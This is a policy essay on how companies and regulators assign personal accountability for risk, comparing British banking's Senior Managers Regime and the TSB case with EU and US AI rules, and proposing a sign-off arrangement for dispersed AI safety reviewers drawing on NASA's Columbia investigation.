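*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 report that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This supports the older findings, although the count includes Rakova and colleagues' study and many of the others also rely on interviews. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, a large AI developer.

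The review also shows that some earlier findings are out of date. In 2019, more than half of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees worked on their initiatives alone. Studies since 2023 describe more specialist jobs and more routine testing, and some staff now have documentation among their performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing two different samples, though it still measures their impressions.

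These improvements have not necessarily given reviewers more power. Deng and colleagues report that formal review boards remain fairly rare and often lack clear authority or an established place in product development. Their review does not separate its findings by reporting line, so it can't show whether reviewers inside product teams block fewer launches than those outside them.

Researchers who observed the work directly also found resistance. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), they sat in on meetings at one technology organisation in 2023, intending to improve its templates and checklists. They concluded that the more pressing problem was that project staff did not want to engage with the process. They warn against generalising from one organisation, but their observations lend some support to the interview accounts.

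Putting responsibility in local teams can work. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees listed embedded roles and shared accountability among the newer practices that helped them, along with procedures for holding teams to their commitments and for escalating problems to management. Companies can easily adopt embedded roles and shared accountability without those procedures. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes central teams that offer optional guidance and templates, while local teams interpret the company's principles differently.

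*Making the Right Thing* (2025) reports that several technology and consulting firms have instead set up central AI governance teams, which help decide which ideas the company should pursue.

Most of this research covers older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues call for studies inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Access is the main obstacle. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) draws on research done inside an organisation, with direct access to its development teams, which outsiders rarely get. A researcher with similar access to one of the large AI developers could follow an objection from the first meeting to the launch decision and see where it was dropped.

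## British banking: managers personally answerable by law

Since 2016, British law has required banks to match each of their most important duties to a named senior manager. If the bank breaks the rules in that manager's area, a regulator can fine the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament wrote this law, the Senior Managers Regime, after the 2008 financial crisis. The state had spent up to £133 billion rescuing banks, and very few of the people who ran them had faced any penalty.

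### How bank leaders avoided blame

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, investigated how this had happened. *Changing banking for good* (2013), its report, describes two defences used by senior executives. They first said they had not known what their staff were doing. Nobody punished them for what they could not see, so they had a reason not to look. If they could not claim ignorance, they said that everybody had taken part in the decision. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects commit the murder together.

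Regulators already vetted senior bankers, but mostly when they took up a post. The old rules did not adequately define each banker's responsibilities, so regulators who wanted to penalise someone had trouble establishing who had been responsible. The commission also thought the three lines model had blurred responsibility in many banks and given them a false sense of security.

Under its remedy, a committee could still make decisions and a manager could still hand tasks to her staff, but one person would answer for the result, because "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere".

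### From a list of duties to a named person

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety and soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers and markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) explains most of the current process:

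1. The PRA publishes a list of 30 "prescribed responsibilities", such as maintaining the bank's capital and managing its outsourcing. The bank must give every one that applies to it to a senior manager.
2. The bank writes a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager. The PRA suggests up to 300 words on each duty and objects to statements that read like generic job descriptions.
3. The bank draws up a management responsibilities map, which sets out who is responsible for what across the whole firm and how its management fits together.
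4. The regulator compares the candidate's skills and experience with the duties in her statement, and she cannot start until it approves her.
5. When she leaves, her successor needs to know what she knew. The commission recommended that she write a handover certificate explaining how she had carried out her duties and which problems remained. The PRA expects banks to use their statements and maps when they prepare a successor.
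6. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can examine whether she took reasonable steps to prevent it.

Two managers may share a prescribed responsibility, but each then answers for all of it. The PRA gives the example of two people of equal rank who run a trading division, one focusing on shares and the other on bonds. Both are accountable for the whole division, although the PRA may consider each one's focus when it judges whether they took reasonable steps. If the four groups that approved Meta's chatbot rules had shared responsibility on these terms, the head of each group would have answered for every passage of the rules.

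Some posts also have independence rules. The chief executive cannot chair the board, and the head of internal audit must be separate from the activities they audit.

### Finding a duty that nobody holds

Suppose a bank closes its operations department and divides the staff among three other departments. The people who manage computer suppliers go to technology, those who manage call-centre contractors go to retail banking, and those who negotiate contracts go to finance. The head of operations, who was responsible for all outsourcing, leaves the bank.

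After the reorganisation, the responsibilities map still shows the departed head of operations beside "outsourcing". The bank must give that duty to another senior manager, or to several who will each answer for all of it. The new organisation chart doesn't show this gap because it starts from the people, who all still have managers, while the map must also account for a list of duties.

The PRA generally expects a major reorganisation to appear in the statement of responsibilities of the senior manager who runs it, so there is also someone to ask if a duty is lost during the change.

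The method reveals gaps only in listed duties, so a new kind of risk can have no owner without leaving a blank. A bank can also fill a blank with the name of a manager who has no real control over the work. To guard against this, the commission wanted regulators to require that formal duties match "the realities of power and influence within a bank". Since April 2026, firms have also had up to six months to tell regulators about changes to their maps, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, a legal commentary on the reforms.

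### TSB's computer migration

In April 2018 TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved from the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve them.

Almost five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer. According to its *Final Notice* (2023), he was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for TSB's relationship with its main supplier, SABIS, which built the platform and would run it. TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's services unstable.

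SABIS belonged to Sabadell, the Spanish bank that had bought TSB. Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB, so he knew the supplier well and may have trusted it too readily.

TSB had good reasons to check whether SABIS could do the job. SABIS relied on 85 other companies, and TSB had no direct contracts with those working on the platform. In October 2017 a report to the board warned that TSB still could not understand all the risks of SABIS's service. Services that had moved to the new platform early, including the mobile app and cash machines, had run into problems. TSB postponed the migration once, partly at Abarca's urging, but it never formally reassessed SABIS's ability.

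The last checks took place over two weeks:

| Date in April 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 April | SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready |
| 5 April | SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident. Three of the four suppliers had replied, and some tests were unfinished |
| 10 April | The fourth supplier replied. TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a separate copy of the Lloyds system |
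| 17 April | The remaining tests ended, and Abarca attested in writing that SABIS was prepared |
| 18 April | The board received the recommendation to go ahead |
| 20–22 April | TSB migrated |

The PRA objected to how much Abarca relied on the letter of 5 April. Part of it was SABIS's prediction about unfinished tests: "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". All but one of the confirmations came with tasks or tests still to complete. Abarca did not establish whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' answers, and he did not ask for an updated letter in the 13 days before the decision.

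He then passed the assurance on to the board in a single paragraph, saying he was satisfied that it "can be relied upon". The letter itself was in an electronic data room but not in the board's papers. The directors could not tell from their 972-page memorandum that SABIS's confirmation was partly a forecast.

The PRA expected Abarca to find out what SABIS had actually completed and how it supervised the companies it depended on, but not to test the software himself. TSB had to oversee the work in practice as well as have contracts that met the PRA's rules. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 2026, when it relied on an outside evaluator's settings to keep its tests off the internet.

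The PRA started with 15% of Abarca's annual income of about £777,000, or £116,600. It then deducted 30% because he settled early, leaving a fine of £81,620, about a tenth of his annual income. The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, according to FX News Group's *UK regulator fines former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank*.

### Ten years with few cases

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) says the regime is "widely regarded" as having made firms safer and sounder. This is a regulator's opinion of its own rules. Testing it fairly would be difficult because the regime began for British banks in 2016, amid other reforms after the financial crisis, and there was no similar group of British banks without it to compare.

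Regulators have rarely used the regime to punish anyone. Mondaq's May 2026 commentary found no cases under its main statutory duty and no noticeable rise in action against individuals. The PRA penalised Abarca under a separate conduct rule, which also requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps. O'Connor, a legal writer, called the penalty a "relatively rare example".

There may be few cases because managers have become more careful or because regulators find cases hard to bring, and we can't tell which from the count alone. Mondaq's commentary credits the regime with defining senior people's responsibilities and improving governance. The commission wanted the regime both to make duties clear and to lead to punishment, and the evidence is stronger that it does the first.

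The government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed a second round of changes, which National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) summarises. Under these, banks could appoint some senior managers, including the head of internal audit and the chair of the risk committee, by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for its approval. The PRA would receive about 43% fewer approval applications, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). Chief executives and chief risk officers would still need approval. So would executives in charge of operations and technology, because of the risks from AI and cyber incidents.

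Banks would also have to keep their statements and maps up to date but would no longer routinely send them to the regulators. This would save work, but a regulator might discover a neglected map only after something had gone wrong. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026) reports that the regulators recognise that lighter rules may bring more risk. Banks would still have to name individuals, who would remain liable. The regulators plan to bring in the changes in the second half of 2027.

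### Does it produce scapegoats?

If the law makes one person answerable, everyone else may escape responsibility. TSB's migration involved an executive committee, a risk department, internal auditors and outside consultants who wrote more than 40 reports, and the board had ultimate oversight. It might seem unfair to fine one man for what so many people failed to prevent.

The PRA fined Abarca for his own omissions, not simply because the computers failed. It concluded that his conduct was "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his post. If he had obtained the test results, questioned the suppliers' reservations and shown the board the letter, he would probably have had a good defence even if the platform had still failed. The PRA had already penalised the bank, and it did not find that he had been reckless or dishonest.

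Abarca's case also meets Thompson's condition that people should face sanctions only if they could reasonably have thought they were responsible. His duties were in writing, and he sat on the committees that ran the migration.

The objection still has some force. Abarca settled, so no contested hearing tested the PRA's account, and the directors who accepted his single paragraph could have asked to see the letter. One of the commission's recommendations would have increased the risk of unfairness by requiring the senior managers concerned to prove that they took all reasonable steps, once a regulator had successfully acted against their bank.

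Scapegoating is most likely when the named person has little power. A company could give the title of risk owner to a junior manager who cannot delay a launch, then dismiss her when the launch goes badly. The commission tried to prevent this by recommending that a senior manager should never report to someone in the British organisation who was outside the regime. Everyone above that manager would then have formal duties too, and would have to answer for any orders they gave her.

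### Does it produce paperwork?

The regime also covers less senior staff, whom firms must certify every year as fit for their jobs. In June 2025 about 139,000 people held certificates for some 262,000 functions, according to Treasury figures in Mondaq's *FAQs On Proposed Reforms To The UK Senior Managers And Certification Regime*. The regulators now propose to abolish this certification system.

The documents for senior managers are much shorter. At the suggested maximum of 300 words each, descriptions of all 30 prescribed responsibilities would total 9,000 words, although a large bank would also need to describe other duties.

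Paperwork can also hide the facts it should record. Before the migration, the head of each business area at TSB had to attest that the area was ready. The attestations were identical, except for the extra paragraph about SABIS in Abarca's. A board can learn from a signature on standard wording who answers for a decision, but very little about whether the decision is sound.

### What only a regulator can add

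A company can draw up a list of duties, a map of responsibilities and a handover note without any law, but it can't create an outside regulator with the power to block a senior appointment, fine an executive personally or ban her from the industry. Its board can dismiss an executive or cut her pay, but the directors may have supported the release that caused the harm, and she can still join a competitor.

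A regulator can also find out what happened. The PRA traced TSB's decision to a particular letter and the paragraph in which Abarca vouched for it. By contrast, OpenAI has not identified who approved the restart before the Hugging Face breach.

AI developers mostly have no regulator with these powers over individuals. The FTC's privacy order comes closest, because it exposes Meta's chief executive and compliance officers to penalties for a false certification. But the PRA found only that Abarca had relied on an assurance without checking it properly, not that he had been dishonest, so a rule that punished only false statements might not have applied to him.

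## AI laws and codes that require someone to own the risk

None of the main AI laws and codes that the European Union and American states had adopted by December 2026 stops a developer from splitting up its review team, and most do not require the company to name the person who accepts a risk. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, because it describes duties for particular executives. California, New York and Illinois make large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit their models' worst risks. Six companies have also signed a voluntary White House accord.

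| Instrument | Must the company name a risk owner? | Must that person be independent? | Must it report a reorganisation? | Who can punish a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, among its executives, if it follows the Code's standard arrangement | The owner need not be, but a second executive who monitors the risk must be | Only through an update to its framework | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
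| California's SB 53 | No, but it must describe its internal governance | No | Only through an update to its framework | The attorney general. Employees can sue over retaliation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, but it must publish a framework | No | Only through an update to its framework | The state. Private citizens cannot sue |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, but its framework must cover internal governance | No, though an outside auditor must be | Only through its framework and the yearly audit | The attorney general |
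| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Only the outside auditor | No | These laws regulate auditors |
| White House accord | No, but it must have an internal team and a board committee | The board committee and the outside auditor | No | Nobody |
| NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | They call for assigned roles | No | No, but it should keep its own documents current | Nobody, though a company can lose an ISO certificate |

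### Four roles in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to deal with "systemic risk", which includes large-scale harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. The Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commit to defining "clear responsibilities for managing the systemic risks stemming from their models" at every level of the organisation, giving the people who hold them enough resources, and promoting a healthy attitude to risk (Commitment 8).

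The Code lists four responsibilities and a standard way to allocate them:

1. Oversight goes to a committee of the board or another independent body.
2. Ownership goes to executives who run research or product development. They manage the risks and assign parts of the job to managers below them.
3. Support and monitoring, including risk assessment, goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer. This person must not also be responsible for research or products.
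4. Assurance goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board or a similar body whether the company's risk management is adequate.

Apart from oversight, these roles closely match the three lines model. The Code is stricter about the second line, however, because the monitoring executive must not be involved in the business that creates the risk.

A company that adopts the whole arrangement counts as meeting this part of the Code. A company can instead choose a different arrangement that suits its structure, so the strictest rule on independence is optional, and the Code itself is voluntary.

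Under the standard arrangement, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, could not be the executive who monitors risk, because she is also responsible for research. Jared Kaplan may have had the same problem at Anthropic when he became Responsible Scaling Officer while serving as chief science officer. Google's reported transfer of about 90 responsibility staff to global affairs fits the Code better, as long as their executive does not also run research or products. OpenAI and Anthropic may have given the monitoring role to someone else, and the Code does not require them to name that person publicly.

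Signatories must describe in their frameworks how they have allocated responsibility for systemic risk, and must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public gets a summary at most. The AI Office may therefore know which body at Google is "the appropriate governance function" that accepts the most serious risks, although a company could write its confidential description just as vaguely.

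The promise of resources covers staff, money, information and computing power. This matters because a reviewer whose team has been split up may keep her job title but lose the computing time she needs to test a model. The Code also gives examples of a healthy attitude to risk. One is that staff are independent enough to give an unbiased assessment. Another is that the company does not retaliate, through dismissal or bad performance reviews, against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. These are only indicators, but they address fears that interviewees described to researchers.

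The Code's requirements for recording decisions are weaker. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments, but they need not keep the information in one place and may compile it only when the AI Office asks. Elsewhere the Code warns that information about the events leading up to an incident is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". OpenAI's teams had that problem before the Hugging Face breach, and a company that assembles its records only on request could easily have it too.

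Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements for any model they cover, but it can do so in another way.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a developer with a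 turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million. The company would pay this, because the Act gives the Commission no power to fine the executive who approved the release.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and how models are monitored after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

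In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. According to a press report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. An honest answer about changed practices might well mention a reorganisation. The reported questions do not cover who decided to continue or restart a test, which is also the main thing missing from OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face breach.

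None of these sources reports a fine or a withdrawn model. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, The Future Society and other groups urge the EU to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also want it to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding obligations depend on the companies' own declarations. This would take staff, and in a statement published with the Code, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, although they expected the chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 developers.

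The AI Act also has a more direct rule about internal responsibility, but it applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems will have to set out the responsibilities of their managers and other staff in a written accountability framework. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery.

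### California holds companies to what they publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, in the words of the bill summary on CalMatters. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", among other subjects. The company chooses these practices. It could name an officer who must approve every release, or write only that responsibilities are clearly allocated.

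Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI, including accountability and governance, and found that it aligned with them only partially or vaguely. That may be a harsh standard for a law mainly about disclosure. A legislature that prescribed one management structure for every developer might also choose badly, since there is little evidence about which works best.

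The law has more force once a company has published something specific, because the company must then follow it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts this but points out that the state has no systematic way to check that companies comply. The attorney general would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and his own suspicions.

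California's SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue an employer that retaliates and recover their lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A reviewer on a central safety team clearly qualifies. She may not if the company moves her into a product group and gives her a general engineering job. California's older whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported something illegal. A company that splits up its safety team could reduce the number of people SB 53 protects without dismissing anyone.

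### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the main duties that New York, California and Illinois share, which require developers to publish a framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and register with the state. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company whose incident staff are spread over several groups will find 72 hours hard to meet unless one person is responsible for filing the report.

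SB 315, which Illinois enacted in 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Neither New York nor California requires an independent audit, and New York's law also has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

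Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework requirements, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists "internal governance" among the subjects a framework must address. If a developer's framework requires a safety committee to approve every release, an auditor can ask for the committee's minutes and may find that it stopped meeting in March. Neither New York nor California would routinely discover that lapse.

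According to Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The developer must also keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, so a later investigator could compare the auditor's findings with the company's response.

Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process for employees. The company must update the employee every month and send its officers and directors a summary of reports every quarter. After a responsible-AI team is split up, this may be more useful than the audit, because it gives an embedded reviewer a way to reach the directors without going through her product manager. But the summary can take up to three months to reach them, which is too late for an objection to next week's launch.

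The penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. They regulate who may do audits but don't require developers to hire an auditor. From January 2029 only registered auditors may assess whether a company's internal AI controls meet state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations" with state credentials. Developers have some reason to pay for an audit because it can help reduce their legal liability for harm.

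The independence rules are stricter than anything these states require inside a developer. An auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work or accept a job if a financial, business or employment interest could be expected to affect its judgement. It also may not assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject at the audited company in the past 12 months. A reviewer who leaves a developer after her team breaks up would have to wait a year before auditing the work she used to oversee. This is sensible, but the outsiders who best understand the old arrangements can't check the new ones straight away.

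On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that brings some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside the offices of leading developers, where an auditor would be much more likely to notice that a review team had disappeared.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of control:

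- Internal controls on its models during training and deployment, including controls to stop them hacking other systems.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An "independent committee of the board of directors" that receives reports from all of these people, in the accord's words, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes.

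On paper, this structure is good and in some ways more demanding than the state laws. OpenAI already has a Safety and Security Committee on its board. Google would probably need something new, since its AGI Futures Council only gives advice and includes senior managers as well as directors. Meta's independent privacy committee, which the FTC order requires, covers a narrower subject.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose an evaluator and agree with that evaluator on what to examine. The internal team reports to the board committee on how the controls are working, but the accord does not give the team authority to stop a release. A company that broke its promise would mainly risk embarrassment, although the FTC can act against firms that deceive consumers and might treat a false public safety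 claim as deception.

The signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, so the next Congress may be more willing to try.

### Two voluntary standards

Companies can also follow technical standards. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, recommends that an organisation document who is responsible for managing AI risks and how they communicate, and that senior executives take responsibility for decisions about those risks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, requires top management to assign roles and authority to particular people and tell the rest of the organisation. An outside body can certify that a company meets the ISO standard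 and can withdraw the certificate if the company no longer does. Neither standard requires an independent risk owner or a report to the government when the company reorganises. Both may become more influential in California, because AB 1405 requires auditors to register a procedure that refers to the applicable standards, including those from ISO and NIST.

### A team split the day after publication

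Suppose a large developer publishes its framework, under which a central team of 40 people reviews every new model before release. The next day, the company moves all 40 into product groups.

Splitting up the team probably doesn't break any of the state laws by itself. But the company must still follow the framework it had in place on Monday. If it releases a model on Friday without the central review that framework requires, it violates its own published policy, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty. The company can avoid this by rewriting the framework before the release. Under SB 53, it then has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

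The company could also be in breach of SB 53 if its executives had already decided on the split when they published the framework. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer is carrying out its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An executive who approved the framework knowing that the team was about to be split up would have difficulty relying on that exception. The case could therefore depend on whether a written record shows when the decision was made.

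If the framework says only that "qualified staff" review each model, the company can split the team without changing a word, and Friday's release does not breach the framework as long as someone qualified has reviewed the model. The company avoids a breach because it promised less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, does not name the team that evaluates models. A law that enforces whatever a company publishes gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave out teams, posts and names.

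An audit in Illinois would help only with the first version of the framework, because the auditor could notice that the team no longer exists, though possibly up to a year later. With the second version, she could confirm that qualified people did the reviews but would have little basis for objecting that these reviewers now report to the managers who want to release the model.

Careful wording protects a company less under the EU Code, because the Code itself sets some requirements. If the head of research now runs the risk assessments, the company has departed from the standard arrangement and has to justify the new one. If the 40 reviewers no longer have enough time or computing power, the company may have broken its promise to provide adequate resources. The AI Office could investigate either change, whatever the company's framework says about teams.

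The AI Office might not find out about the split for some time, however. A signatory has to keep its description of responsibilities up to date and send the AI Office any update within five business days. Those five days begin when the company approves the new text, so if approval takes three months, the report can take that long too. The company must reassess its framework sooner if it has reason to think the split has seriously weakened the framework. The Code's examples of such reasons include serious incidents and less effective safeguards, but not the loss of a review team.

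Of these documents, only the accord calls for a team. In it, each company promises to "empower an internal team" to check its controls. If the 40 reviewers were that team and nobody replaced them, the company would have broken that promise on Tuesday, before it released anything. The board committee could demand an explanation, but only if someone told its members about the split.

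## How to keep sign-off clear when safety staff are dispersed

A company can keep its safety reviewers inside product teams and still know who approved a release, provided it settles a few matters well before launch. The arrangement below has seven parts, and as far as published accounts show, no AI developer has all of them. Nobody has tested them together, so the case for each part depends mostly on what went wrong where it was missing.

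| Part | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One risk owner per release | Each team accepts its own share of the risk and nobody accepts the total | A senior manager's time, and a delay if she is away |
| Reviewers whose pay and promotion lie outside the product's reporting line | A reviewer keeps quiet to protect her career | A central budget, and some distance from the product team |
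| Written stop authority | Everyone assumes that somebody else could have stopped the launch | Some stops will turn out to be unnecessary |
| Decision record with dissent | An objection disappears once someone overrules it | Time to write it, and a document that a court can demand |
| Deadline for escalation | An objection is still waiting for an answer on launch day | Executives must be reachable |
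| One place for incident signals | Separate teams each hold part of a warning | Staff on duty day and night, and many false alarms |
| Handover check before a team closes | A duty disappears with the team that held it | The reorganisation takes weeks longer |

### The owner and the reviewer

In his paper on the three lines model, Schuett suggests that responsibility for managing risk at an AI developer should start with the manager who develops a product, or with the research lead in a smaller laboratory. It should then rise through middle managers to the executive in charge of products or research. He advises against splitting the top job between executives because that can dilute responsibility.

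For each release, the risk owner should be the lowest manager in that chain who controls every part of the product and can delay its launch. In the earlier example of a voice assistant built by four teams, that would be the manager all four team leads report to. A team lead can't see the total risk, and a chief executive who owned every release would soon be signing documents without reading them.

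A product's owner wants it to succeed, so someone else has to challenge her. Schuett would make a chief risk officer answer for how the company manages risk, while product executives answer for the risks themselves. Under this arrangement, reviewers sit with the engineers but belong to the risk officer's department, which decides their pay and promotion. A product manager may comment on a reviewer's work but doesn't rate it.

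Schuett would rather enlarge an existing risk department than set up a new one for AI, since another team could blur responsibility. But he notes that risk departments at large technology companies deal mostly with business risks, such as lawsuits and damage to reputation. Their staff may not know how to test a model. A company that has just dispersed its responsible-AI team still employs people who know how, and can have them report to the risk department while they stay in their current teams.

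### Safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

The best evidence for separate reporting lines comes from spaceflight. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because foam from its fuel tank had struck a wing during launch. All seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

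After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters. But safety staff at the space centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked, and a programme's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy". Government auditors objected to this arrangement in 1990, and NASA had still not changed it 13 years later. An AI company could repeat the mistake by giving reviewers an independent manager while letting product teams pay for their hours.

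Kennedy Space Center had dispersed its safety staff into the directorate that prepared shuttles for flight. The investigators thought this made the staff more dependent on the shuttle programme and reduced effective oversight. At Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the centre, the programme and headquarters, and was expected to independently assess their own work.

Even so, the investigators found that safety practices on the "shop floor" were effective. But nobody in the programme's management was responsible for assessing the shuttle's total risk, and since 2001 NASA had not required Boeing, a contractor, to analyse hazards above the level of individual subsystems. Embedded AI reviewers are likely to have the same strengths and weaknesses.

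The investigators compared NASA with organisations whose safety engineers did not depend on programme managers. The US Navy's reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, had helped keep the failure rate of expendable launch vehicles to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. These figures don't isolate the effect of reporting lines, because the Navy also trained its staff intensively on past accidents and the Air Force's rockets may have been different from the commercial sector's.

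Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins" (Warwick, Flight International). The investigators wanted an independent technical authority with complete control over specifications, requirements and waivers, according to Spaceflight Now's summary of their report.

NASA created independent engineering capacity before shuttles flew again in July 2005, according to BTW Media. The first flight still shed a large piece of foam, from a different area of the tank, but this time NASA paused flights and redesigned the tank. It had kept flying without a convincing explanation after a foam strike two missions before Columbia's. The Columbia accident had changed many other things at NASA too, so the new engineers can take only part of the credit.

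### Stopping a release and settling the argument

NASA told the Columbia investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the investigators found that this was not true in practice. Stop authority needs a document stating who holds it, who deputises, what it covers and who may lift a stop, because a general invitation to speak up does not give anyone that authority.

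In 2002 a task force proposed that every shuttle launch should require "three keys", held by NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety organisation. The investigators thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent group should be able to halt preparations. An AI company could manage with two keys, held by the risk owner and the reviewer. If the reviewer withheld hers, only the chief risk officer or the chief executive could overrule her, in writing, and the board's risk committee would receive a copy that day.

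The chief executive can still force a launch through unless the board or a regulator stops him, but he can no longer claim he didn't know of an objection.

Disagreements also need a time limit. For example, the reviewer and the product manager could have two working days to agree. If they can't, the dispute would go automatically to the risk owner and the chief risk officer for one day, then to the chief executive for one more. Nobody may release the product in the meantime. If a system is already doing damage, the limit has to be in minutes, as it is in OpenAI's rule for severe alerts.

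An automatic deadline helps because junior staff often don't press their concerns. During Columbia's last flight, engineers at two NASA centres exchanged worried emails about the foam, but the emails never reached the mission's managers. Those managers had also refused a request for photographs of the damage, so engineers had to prove the danger without the evidence they needed. Holding the release until someone decides puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

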